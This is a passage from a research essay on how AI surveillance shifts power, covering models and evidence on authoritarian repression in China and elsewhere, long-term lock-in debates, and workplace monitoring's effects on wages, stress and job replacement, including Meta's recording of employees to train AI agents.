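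Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, used a mathematical model to examine whether repression really makes rulers less secure. In the model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both see the same public sign, such as the mood at a rally. A popular ruler always appears popular. An unpopular one appears popular with probability *q*, which rises with repression because more people pretend. If *p* is the chance that he was popular before anyone saw the sign, the chance that his apparent popularity is genuine is:

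p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising always keeps him in power, but it is costly, though less so in a very repressive state that already has the forces on its payroll. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition may challenge him, and a challenge removes him if he is unpopular. The opposition challenges him only if its chance of winning makes the attempt worthwhile.

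The table illustrates this with invented figures. Power is worth 1, mounting a challenge subtracts 0.3 from the opposition's payoff, and the ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular.

| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler appears popular | Chance that apparent popularity is genuine | Value of power after the cost of mobilising | What happens if he appears popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
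| Low | 10% | 87% | 0.1 | Nobody challenges him, so he need not mobilise |
| Medium | 50% | 57% | 0.5 | He gambles that he is popular, and the opposition challenges him |
| High | 90% | 43% | 0.8 | He mobilises, perhaps unnecessarily |

Repression therefore creates the dilemma, but a great deal of it also makes mobilising easy, so a moderately repressive ruler is the most likely to repeat Ceaușescu's mistake. He can improve his odds by holding a partly rigged election, which he always wins if he is popular and sometimes loses if he isn't. Because he can lose, a victory is believable enough to deter a challenge. In the middle row, the best such election would raise his chance of survival from 57 to 82 per cent.

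We can extend the example to estimate roughly how much surveillance helps a ruler. Suppose the ruler in the middle row could learn from surveillance whether he was really popular, but the opposition could not. He could then mobilise only when he was unpopular, which would raise the average value of his position from 0.57 to 0.79. For the highly repressive ruler, the value would rise only from 0.80 to 0.89. On these figures, accurate surveillance helps the moderately repressive ruler most. Nobody has measured where real governments fall on this scale.

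### Stopping opponents before they organise

A ruler who knows he is unpopular still has to find the people who might organise against him. Preventive repression means acting against opponents before they organise, rather than punishing them afterwards. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled how technology affects preventive repression. In their model, a government chooses how much effort to put into prevention and an opposition group chooses how much to put into organising. Technology makes both easier. For example, activists can coordinate by phone, and the police can use the same phones to locate them.

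These effects do not cancel out, because the two sides respond to each other differently. When the opposition works harder, the government has more to fear and represses more. That repression makes the opposition's work more likely to fail, so the opposition does less. Even a technology that helped only the activists would lead the government to repress more. Dragu and Lupu conclude that technological progress increases both preventive repression and the chance that it succeeds, even though organising has become easier.

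But a technology that only made organising easier would leave a ruler worse off, because any movement he failed to prevent would be stronger. The model implies that he would ban such a technology if he could. Governments that can block some tools and allow others are therefore in the best position.

If prevention works, police have fewer protests to break up violently. Dragu and Lupu warn that a fall in killings and mass arrests may then look like progress on human rights when it partly reflects better control. Their conclusions come from a theoretical model, not data, and depend on technology making prevention cheaper. AI very probably does make it cheaper, since it reduces the cost of reading messages and identifying faces.

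### Arresting a few instead of paying everyone

Governments can also keep people quiet by making them better off. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that dictators do this partly because they can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones. Radicals are strongly inclined to protest. Moderates are more numerous and might join a protest, but their support is cheaper to buy. If the police can't identify the radicals, the ruler can pay for welfare and public services for everyone, which leaves the radicals with few followers. If surveillance identifies the radicals, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

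Suppose a government could satisfy a million people with benefits costing 200 yuan each, or watch and jail 500 organisers at 100,000 yuan each. The benefits would cost 200 million yuan and the policing 50 million. But the cheaper policy works only if the police can find most of the organisers. Bribing the organisers is unattractive because they would ask for a lot and might protest anyway. Xu's theory is mainly about stable dictatorships that are not rentier states. Rentier states are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing their citizens' work, and they have more money to buy off particular groups.

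Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's central government began funding in 2001. The first phase built population databases, systems for tracking people's identity documents and tools for monitoring the internet. The second phase focused on street cameras. Counties completed their systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had a system with changes over the same period in counties that didn't. Counties with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists. They also invested less in agriculture and provided less welfare and fewer other public goods.

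The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which might be wrong if the authorities introduced the system first where they expected trouble. Xu's results held after several statistical corrections for this. A simpler explanation for the cuts is that running the new systems used up money counties would have spent on services, without any county deciding that it no longer needed to buy support. Central funding makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because local security spending rose too.

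If Xu is right, surveillance harms many people whom the police never visit, because the government spends less on keeping moderates content. Xu concludes that better-informed dictatorships leave their citizens worse off. This spending is unlikely to stop entirely, because people who are angry enough may protest without experienced organisers, and for now most rulers still need healthy, educated workers to tax.

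### Police AI and unrest in China

Much of the Golden Shield Project did not use modern AI. The best evidence on AI itself comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of face recognition in Chinese prefectures, which are administrative areas usually centred on a city. The researchers used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats of action such as boycotts. They also searched almost three million government purchase contracts and found 28,023 between public security bodies and face recognition firms.

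The researchers first asked whether unrest led the police to buy AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), police AI contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both, so the researchers also looked only at unrest that they could predict from the weather. When there are protests elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people also protest locally, and officials don't control the weather. The increase estimated this way was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

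It was harder to find out whether the AI then reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. The researchers therefore looked at weather that usually led to unrest and tested whether it had less effect where the police already had more AI.

| What a prefecture already had more of | Reduction in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
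|---|---|
| Police face recognition AI | About a quarter |
| Police AI together with high-resolution cameras | At least half |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |
| Recent unrest | No clear reduction |

The first two rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. The last two help rule out other explanations. If AI purchases were merely a sign of competent local government, AI purchases for hospitals should also have been associated with less unrest. If people were tired of protesting or afraid after an earlier crackdown, recent unrest should have reduced the effect of the weather.

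This is good but not conclusive evidence that the technology helped. The weather was effectively random, but the amount of AI the police had was not, so a force that bought a lot of it may also have improved in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The data on unrest come from the news, so a police force that became better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest and that the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of event.

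The study also measures local unrest, which does not necessarily threaten the regime. The researchers say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Local protests can even help the central government by revealing which officials are governing badly, so a ruler who prevents them may lose information he needs.

Governments may also have to keep improving their systems. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people more obedient at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. Police demand for these systems helps improve them. According to Beraja and colleagues, firms that won a first police contract after local unrest produced about 49 per cent more software products over the next two years and became three times as likely to begin exporting.

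### When enforcers refuse

A year after buying face recognition, Chinese police forces were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that having fewer people involved could be dangerous. Autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and there is often a limit to how inhumane those people are willing to be. An autocracy that used sufficiently powerful AI would not have this limit. He also worries that in democracies, an AI system might need so few operators that a small group could get around the usual safeguards. Staff can also restrain a government by revealing what it does, as Snowden did, and a system with fewer employees has fewer people who might do this.

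The events of 1989 give Amodei's argument mixed support. In Leipzig the East German authorities held back. In Romania security forces shot protesters in Timișoara, and the army changed sides only on the day after Ceaușescu's speech. In China the general commanding the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court jailed him. Other officers led the troops, who killed hundreds of people, possibly more, and the Communist Party is still in power.

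Some regimes have found enforcers even for mass murder. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, describes a German police battalion of about 500 men. In July 1942, its commander ordered them to kill the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, but offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel able to take part. About a dozen accepted at first, and the battalion shot about 1,500 people. Many of the killers were middle-aged men from Hamburg with no record of fanaticism.

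Rulers' need for human enforcers does little to protect a minority that those enforcers despise or fear. It better protects a large crowd that resembles the enforcers' own families, especially when the regime looks likely to fall and its agents are thinking about what will happen to them afterwards. Even then, the ruler often holds back because he is unsure whether his men will obey. Gehlbach and colleagues mention a related problem, the "punisher's dilemma", in which a ruler must pay people more to suppress a greater threat, so his own threats to punish may not be credible.

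AI surveillance could weaken this restraint long before machines replace soldiers, by helping police find organisers before a protest starts. A soldier may refuse to fire on a huge crowd. Preventive repression still needs people to carry it out, but two police officers sent to detain one organiser at home face a much easier moral decision, and they may never learn what protest they prevented.

A ruler can also use surveillance on his own officials. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32. Reading generals' messages might therefore protect a dictator more than reading everyone else's. But whoever ran the system would also gain great power, and might want to replace him.

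### The narrow corridor

Amodei worries mainly about states that become too strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, also worry about weak states. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that people are free only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak to govern is an "absent Leviathan".

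Bullock and colleagues describe three ways in which AGI could upset this balance. It could take over decisions that now depend on officials' judgement, such as whether to overlook a minor breach of the rules. It could automate whole government departments. And it could change how citizens tell governments what they want, through elections and public consultation. Each could make a state more capable or more oppressive. If AGI strengthened companies, criminals or private groups much more than the state, those groups could take away people's freedom instead.

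The framework is a useful reminder that more state power doesn't always mean less freedom, since people aren't free when their government can't stop a violent gang from attacking them. But it gives no way to measure how wide the corridor is or how close a country is to either edge, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular surveillance system protects people from disorder or gives the state too much power.

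### Ways AI could weaken an autocracy

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are just as likely as democracies to lose control to AI. As governments build AI into their basic functions, he expects it to become a form of power that neither law nor the state can hold to account. This would require AI systems that act much more independently than a camera network or a program that searches messages. A more modest version of the argument is already plausible, because a ruler who depends on software he doesn't understand also depends on the engineers who maintain it, and a hacker or disloyal official who gained control of it could mislead him.

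AI can also leave a ruler less well informed. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that software trained on data from a censored society may repeat the regime's mistakes back to it. If people have learned to praise a failing policy, a model trained on what they write may show that the policy is popular. Frightened officials have always misled rulers in this way, but a ruler who knows that officials lie to protect their careers may trust the software more.

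Good information also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Bullock and colleagues mention a government system for detecting fraudulent companies. The tax department acted slowly and inconsistently on the system's correct warnings because it had no clear process for handling them. Leaders who use digital repression must also consider public anger and damage to their reputations, according to a book extract published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

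These are reasons to doubt that AI will make every autocracy secure, but they don't outweigh the evidence that it can help rulers prevent protests. A ruler can arrest the right few hundred people without an accurate picture of the whole country. He is more likely to misjudge larger questions, such as whether a policy is failing or whether his successor will be loyal.

### Could a surveillance state last for ever?

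In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered the possibility of a government that controls nearly every part of life and never falls. He observed that foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany and that later Soviet and Chinese leaders relaxed the systems of Stalin and Mao, so popular revolt ended none of the three regimes. Caplan concluded that totalitarian regimes have two main weaknesses: when a committed ruler dies, his successors may not share his commitment, and freer, richer countries show that life could be better.

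New technology could deal with the first weakness and a world government with the second. Caplan suggested that better surveillance and brain science could expose disloyal officials, and that longer lives could postpone the succession. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI systems could also preserve an institution's aims for an extremely long time, because people could copy the systems and check that their goals had not changed.

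Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was only 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These figures imply that he thought a single world state was at most 20 per cent likely. He admitted that the numbers involved guesswork, but they show that he most feared a single world state, since he thought surveillance becomes far more dangerous when people have no other country to go to.

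The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been useful or mixed in their effects, but humanity might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". If anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials, a few murderous people could destroy many cities, and a ban would not stop them.

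If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80. Bostrom therefore argued that a world with this kind of technology might need extremely effective preventive policing. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI checked the recordings and sent suspicious ones to human officers. He calculated that this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output at $140 per person per year.

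Such a system would only have to notice someone building the weapon. If the steps are distinctive, that is much easier than predicting who might become a murderer, which AI does badly. But the system would also record every private conversation on Earth, and whoever controlled it could use the recordings for other purposes.

| | Caplan | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | A government that nobody can remove | A cheap weapon that almost anyone can use |
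| What prevents disaster | Many independent countries | Very effective policing and, for some threats, global governance |
| What could make it worse | Uniting the world to prevent other disasters | Leaving some people or places unwatched |
| Main uncertainty | Whether technology can keep successors loyal | Whether a black ball exists |

The two arguments are partly compatible. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident that no black ball exists, and he accepted that the surveillance he described could help a despot and might do more harm than good. Caplan thought permanent totalitarianism unlikely. On his figures, going from many countries to one would raise its risk by about 25 percentage points. If permanent tyranny were as bad as the collapse of civilisation, that increase would be worth accepting in exchange for a cut of more than 25 points in the chance of collapse. Someone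 who thought a black ball very likely could therefore accept all of Caplan's estimates and still side with Bostrom.

They also disagree less about surveillance than about who should run it. Each government could monitor the laboratories and materials needed for the most dangerous weapons, which would preserve the independent countries that Caplan valued. This might work for a weapon that required rare equipment, but it would fail if the weapon needed only things found in an ordinary kitchen, or if one government refused to take part and people went there to build the weapon.

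## What monitoring does to workers' pay and bargaining power

People can usually leave an employer more easily than they can leave a country, so most employers have to offer something to keep them. How much they must offer depends partly on whether they can tell if people are working. If they can't, they have to give people some other reason to work, such as a job too good to risk losing. Monitoring software lets employers check on the work directly, so they have less need to offer jobs that good.

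### Monitoring at work today

Co-op Legal Services, a British company, uses AI from OpenAI to analyse customers' calls and score the staff who answer them on more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026). Managers say the AI only supports the business, but employees and unions have objected to such close monitoring. Burger King has announced Patty, a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you" and alerts them when a soda fountain is running low, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

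Most monitoring is simpler. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 70,316 people across the European Union, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025. Employers digitally tracked the hours of 37 per cent of workers and the comings and goings of 36 per cent, often with swipe cards. They monitored 14 per cent with cameras, the calls or emails of 12 per cent, and the keystrokes, screens or documents of 11 per cent.

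These are averages, and monitoring varied widely between countries and jobs. Half of workers in Romania were monitored by camera, compared with 5 per cent in Germany. Sixty per cent of heavy lorry drivers had a tracking system in their vehicle. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because people can't report monitoring they don't know about, and only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about monitoring.

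The research organisation Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed nearly 1,300 workers in the United States. More than two-thirds were subject to some kind of electronic monitoring, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*. The European survey reported each kind of monitoring separately, so these results don't show that monitoring is more common in the United States than in Europe.

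Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US* reports that 48 per cent of Americans without a bachelor's degree said their employer tracked how fast they completed tasks, compared with 34 per cent of graduates. Still, 69 per cent of all workers thought their employer monitored them an appropriate amount.

Data that employers collect to monitor workers may not stay with the employer and could become commercially available. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes an investigation by three American universities into some of the most common monitoring programs. The programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other details with hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly saying so.

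### Why employers pay more than they have to

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained how wages can rise when employers can't easily observe effort. Suppose every employer paid the lowest wage people would accept, and anyone who lost a job could find an identical one the next day. People would lose nothing by being fired, so they would have no reason to work hard. An employer can solve this by paying more than its rivals, which gives its staff something to lose. When every employer does the same, wages rise and firms hire fewer people, and the risk of unemployment then gives people a reason to work hard.

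The lowest wage at which people choose to work properly is:

w = b + e + (e ÷ q) × (a + s + r)

Here *b* is a worker's income when unemployed, and *e* is the cost to them of effort, expressed in money. The detection rate, *q*, is how quickly the employer catches a slacking worker. Unemployed people find jobs at rate *a*, and people lose or leave jobs for reasons other than slacking at rate *s*. The interest rate, *r*, reflects how much workers discount the future.

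Let *b* be £10,000 a year and *e* be £5,000 a year, and let *a*, *s* and *r* add up to 1. If *q* is 0.5, an employer takes two years on average to catch a slacker and has to pay £25,000 a year. If software raises *q* to 5, the average time falls to about ten weeks and the wage falls to £16,000.

The fraction *e* ÷ *q* is how much better off a person must be with the job than without it for slacking not to be worth the risk. The rest of the wage, *b* + *e*, is 15 with or without the software, which is just enough to make the job no worse than unemployment. Before the software arrived, workers earned 10 more than that minimum because practical obscurity kept their employer from seeing what they were doing. Better detection cuts this extra pay to 1.

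The calculation holds the job-finding rate fixed, which exaggerates the fall in pay. When labour becomes cheaper, firms hire more people. Unemployed people then find work sooner, so dismissal hurts less and employers have to reverse part of the pay cut. If *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05, the original wage of 25 corresponds to an unemployment rate of about 21 per cent. If extra hiring cut unemployment to about 7 per cent, the new wage would be 18 instead of 16.

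In the model, monitoring creates jobs, which is an argument for it, but those jobs are worth less to the people who get them. On these figures, even people who start out unemployed would gain overall only if extra hiring pushed the wage back up to about 23.

Actual wages are less flexible than this. Minimum wages and union agreements limit how far they can fall, and employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so losing a premium would more often mean smaller pay rises or lower starting salaries. Employers also pay well for reasons that monitoring does not affect, such as attracting skilled applicants.

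Software may also measure the wrong things. Bussewitz describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed an interpreter. The managers could measure the length of an appointment much more easily than the quality of the care. Where the important part of a job is hard to measure, an employer may still need to pay workers enough to make them care about keeping the job.

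### Technology that shifts power

Economists often attribute rising wage inequality to new technology making skilled workers more valuable. Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, proposed that technology can also lower some workers' pay by making them easier to watch. Their example is truck driving. Before the 1980s, an employer usually had only a vague idea of where a driver was, so the driver could take advantage of any slack in the schedule. Satellite tracking let the employer find and remove the slack, though the job required the same skills as before.

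Skott and Guy modelled two groups of workers who can choose how hard to work and differ only in how easily firms can monitor them. The table shows what happens in their simulations when firms become twice as good at monitoring the low-power group.

| How easily one group can replace the other | Low-power wage | High-power wage | Low-power effort | Low-power unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easily (elasticity of 1) | 5.35 to 5.73 | 5.42 to 5.90 | 0.63 to 0.72 | 19% to 18% |
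| Less easily (0.5) | 4.65 to 4.63 | 6.00 to 6.73 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 20% to 19% |
| Hardly at all (0.09) | 3.12 to 2.55 | 7.18 to 8.11 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 23% to 25% |

The low-power group works harder in every case, but its pay may rise or fall. For example, a haulage company might monitor its drivers but not its planners. If drivers deliver more but the company can't arrange more loads without more planners, the extra driving is worth little and most of the gain goes to the planners. If the company can manage with fewer planners, the drivers share the gain.

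Skott and Guy think the lower rows are more realistic, because firms usually find it hard to replace workers of one skill level with workers of another. Nobody had measured how easily firms can do this with groups that differ in power. They consider the middle row broadly consistent with the rise in inequality and work effort in the United States and Britain. The usual theory about skills explains the inequality but not the extra effort. The figures come from a simulation, and Skott and Guy do not present monitoring as the whole explanation.

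The economist Daron Acemoglu is more worried about waste. Employers may monitor too much because they gain from lower wages, even though their staff lose the same amount. Suppose the software in the earlier example costs 2 per worker and cuts the wage from 25 to 16. The employer gains 7 and the worker loses 9. If the worker was already making a proper effort and the firm hires nobody extra, the only overall effect is a loss of the 2 spent on software. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argues that such harms come from using AI to strengthen companies and governments against workers and citizens, and are not inherent in the technology. He doubts that competition alone would contain them. In this example, a firm that refused to monitor would have to pay higher wages than its rivals.

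There is little direct evidence on what AI monitoring has done to wages. A 1991 study by the economist Alan Krueger compared American fast-food restaurants run by franchisees, who profit personally from supervising staff closely, with company-owned restaurants run by salaried managers. The company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers about 9 per cent more, but ordinary crew only about 2 per cent more. This fits the theory that people earn more where supervision is looser, although the effect on the lowest-paid staff was small.

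Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. They attribute part of this to AI-enabled monitoring, which makes it easier to tie pay to work. Longer hours could mean that employers have gained bargaining power or that people are choosing to earn more. In the European survey, people whose location or movements were monitored tended to have low incomes, but this may be because employers monitor low-paid jobs more closely.

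Monitoring can also weaken workers' ability to bargain together. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, an American supermarket chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its shops on how likely their staff were to unionise. The scores used more than two dozen measures, including staff morale and the distance to the nearest union office. An employer with such scores can send managers to a shop before a union campaign starts, much as a government can use surveillance for preventive repression. The employer can also fix whatever made the staff unhappy.

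### Performance, stress and autonomy

If monitoring made people much more productive, employers could afford to share the gains. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 73 separate samples containing 17,512 people. The table gives the main correlations from studies that compared monitored and unmonitored people. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

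| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress and strain | 21 | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Task performance | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Job satisfaction | 11 | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 |
| Sense that monitoring invades privacy | 4 | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Autonomy | 3 | −0.12 | −0.33 to 0.10 |

If equal numbers of people were monitored and unmonitored, a correlation of 0.19 would mean that the average monitored person was more stressed than about 65 per cent of the unmonitored people. The equivalent figure for task performance is 59 per cent. The autonomy result comes from only three samples and could easily be due to chance.

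The final version of the study, published in *Personnel Psychology*, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, whereas an earlier version had found a small gain. Both versions found that monitoring increases stress.

The link between monitoring and performance seems to depend on the employer's purpose. In the 2020 version, monitoring for safety or record-keeping had a correlation of 0.20 with task performance, while monitoring without any stated purpose had a correlation of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Stress didn't vary clearly with the purpose. Almost all of this research predates language models, and a program that evaluates every sentence of every call may well affect people differently from one that counts keystrokes.

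Workplace surveys give mixed results. In Europe, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that the intensity of monitoring correlated only very weakly with stress (0.04) and autonomy (−0.07). Conditions were clearly worse for the roughly 2 per cent of workers whose employers combined every form of monitoring with software that allocated and evaluated their work. In the United States, 56 per cent of monitored workers reported feeling stressed at work, compared with 40 per cent of others, according to California Labor Lab's *The impacts of electronic monitoring on worker mental health*. Some of that gap probably reflects the jobs themselves, since warehouse work with tight deadlines would be stressful even without scanners.

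Some field studies did find that monitoring improved people's work. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye*, found that call-centre staff handled calls better when they were electronically assessed more often. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, with sales up about 7 per cent in an early version of the study. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently. Waiters also earned more in tips, so monitoring raised their income, partly because customers rather than the employer paid the tips.

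The evidence on safety is less consistent. A study of 42 hospitals by Bradley Staats and colleagues found that electronic monitoring made staff much more likely to clean their hands when they should. When the monitoring stopped, they cleaned their hands less often than before it began, possibly because it had weakened their own motivation. Alex Scott and colleagues found that truckers broke the limits on driving hours less often after the United States made them log their hours electronically. But accidents did not fall, and drivers at small firms sped more, apparently to make up the time. The Equitable Growth survey also linked intensive productivity monitoring to working at unsafe speeds and to serious injury, though this doesn't prove that the monitoring caused either.

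### Recording people's work to train AI

Recordings of people working can be used to train AI agents as well as to detect slacking. If a recording pairs each screen with what the person did next, a developer can train an agent to predict the next click or keystroke, and the agent can then carry out similar tasks. This could cost workers more than monitoring alone. In the wage example, monitoring can't push pay below 15, because people would rather be unemployed than work for less. If an agent did the same job for 12, no wage would satisfy both the employer and the worker.

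The best-documented case is Meta, which in April 2026 began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. A company memo said that staff could help Meta's models improve "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them.

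Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews and that it had safeguards for sensitive content. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop. Meta did not use the software in Europe because of privacy and employment law.

That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and leave 6,000 positions unfilled. The company said the cuts were for efficiency while it spent heavily on AI infrastructure. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) adds that Meta moved another 7,000 employees to different work.

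Internal documents later showed that Meta's leaders had planned to replace many people with AI. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, executives drew up "Project OT" at a retreat in January and considered cutting many teams by as much as 60 per cent. They planned layoffs for May and November. The night before the May layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed course, and Meta stopped planning the November round.

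The recordings are very unlikely to have caused the May layoffs, because Meta had been collecting them for only about a month and had planned the cuts before the recording began. No agent trained on the recordings has been confirmed to have taken over the work of the people it learned from at Meta. But replacing staff was clearly the purpose of the wider plan, and employees had good reason to connect the recordings with the layoffs.

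By May, Meta's employees were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that its agents were not delivering the productivity gains it had hoped for. The documents don't show which problem mattered more. The employees' anger probably carried more weight because Meta still needed them. Agents have improved since then, so a company that tried the same plan now might depend less on its staff.

How much the recordings threaten a particular job depends on what they capture. Meta's spokesman gave examples such as clicking buttons and navigating drop-down menus, which almost every office worker can do. An experienced engineer is valued more for knowing why an obvious solution will fail, and a record of clicks shows which solution the engineer chose but not why they rejected the others. But a company could also collect messages, documents and recorded meetings, where people often explain their reasons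 to colleagues.

Employers were trying to capture workers' knowledge long before AI. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who promoted timing workers with a stopwatch, wrote in 1911 that managers should gather the traditional knowledge that workmen had kept to themselves. Once managers had written down how to do a job, they could teach it to someone they could pay less. An AI agent trained on an employee's work goes further because the company can copy it as often as it likes and keep it after the employee leaves.

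One person gains little by refusing to be recorded, since the employer can usually use a colleague's recordings instead. A group can ask for more, as Hollywood actors did when they went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that requires studios to get their consent and pay them before using digital replicas of them. Few workers have protections as strong. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that 38 per cent of the American union members surveyed had a contract with at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common provisions only required the employer to tell workers that it was using such tools.

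## The argument that rulers and firms will need people less

Workers have little bargaining power when their employer can easily replace them, and several writers on AI argue that the same could happen to citizens. Their argument has four premises:

1. States and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need their labour, taxes, military service and cooperation.
2. AI can supply these things, or make them unnecessary.
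3. States and firms will then have less reason to serve people.
4. Surveillance will stop people from resisting together, which is the main check that would remain.

### Versions of the argument

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, starts from the fact that democracy was rare for about five thousand years and has been common for about two hundred. This alone is weak evidence that democracy will fade, because industrial economies are just as recent and few people expect them to disappear. But Garfinkel also gives an explanation for democracy's spread, which he takes from Acemoglu and Robinson. Landowners feared democracy because voters could divide up their land. Factory owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build elsewhere, and they gained from having educated workers. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, because crowds in cities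 could riot and mass armies needed willing conscripts.

Garfinkel thinks automation could reverse all of this. Most people might live on welfare payments and vote for heavy redistribution, and the rich would get nothing in return. The rich would then have fewer reasons to tolerate democracy and a new reason to end it. Garfinkel mentions machines that suppress protests, but he gives surveillance no separate role.

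*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a coup or a rebellious AI. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying, because economies and states stop working if people don't take part. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the work, and competition pushes firms and countries to let it, because those that insist on using people fall behind. Firms don't need surveillance to replace their staff when rivals do, so it matters only in the part of the argument about the state, where it helps security forces predict and stop unrest.

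Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One reason is that a government funded by oil gains little by educating its people. Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" for the same loss of incentive in governments and companies that get their income from AI. Surveillance is a secondary part of their argument, as one of the reasons they doubt that revolts could rescue people in autocracies. They also reject Bostrom's proposal for universal monitoring, because they think that putting so much control in one place would help bring the curse about.

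A forum post, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, comes closest to making the full argument. It lists surveillance first among three ways citizens could lose leverage, before automated production and autonomous weapons.

### Armies, taxes and the vote

The link between being needed and having political rights is easiest to see in war. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, reports that most European universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. In 1918, for example, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and most women over 30. One explanation is that a government can't credibly promise to reward soldiers after a war, because by then it no longer needs them. Giving them the vote lets them enforce the promise themselves.

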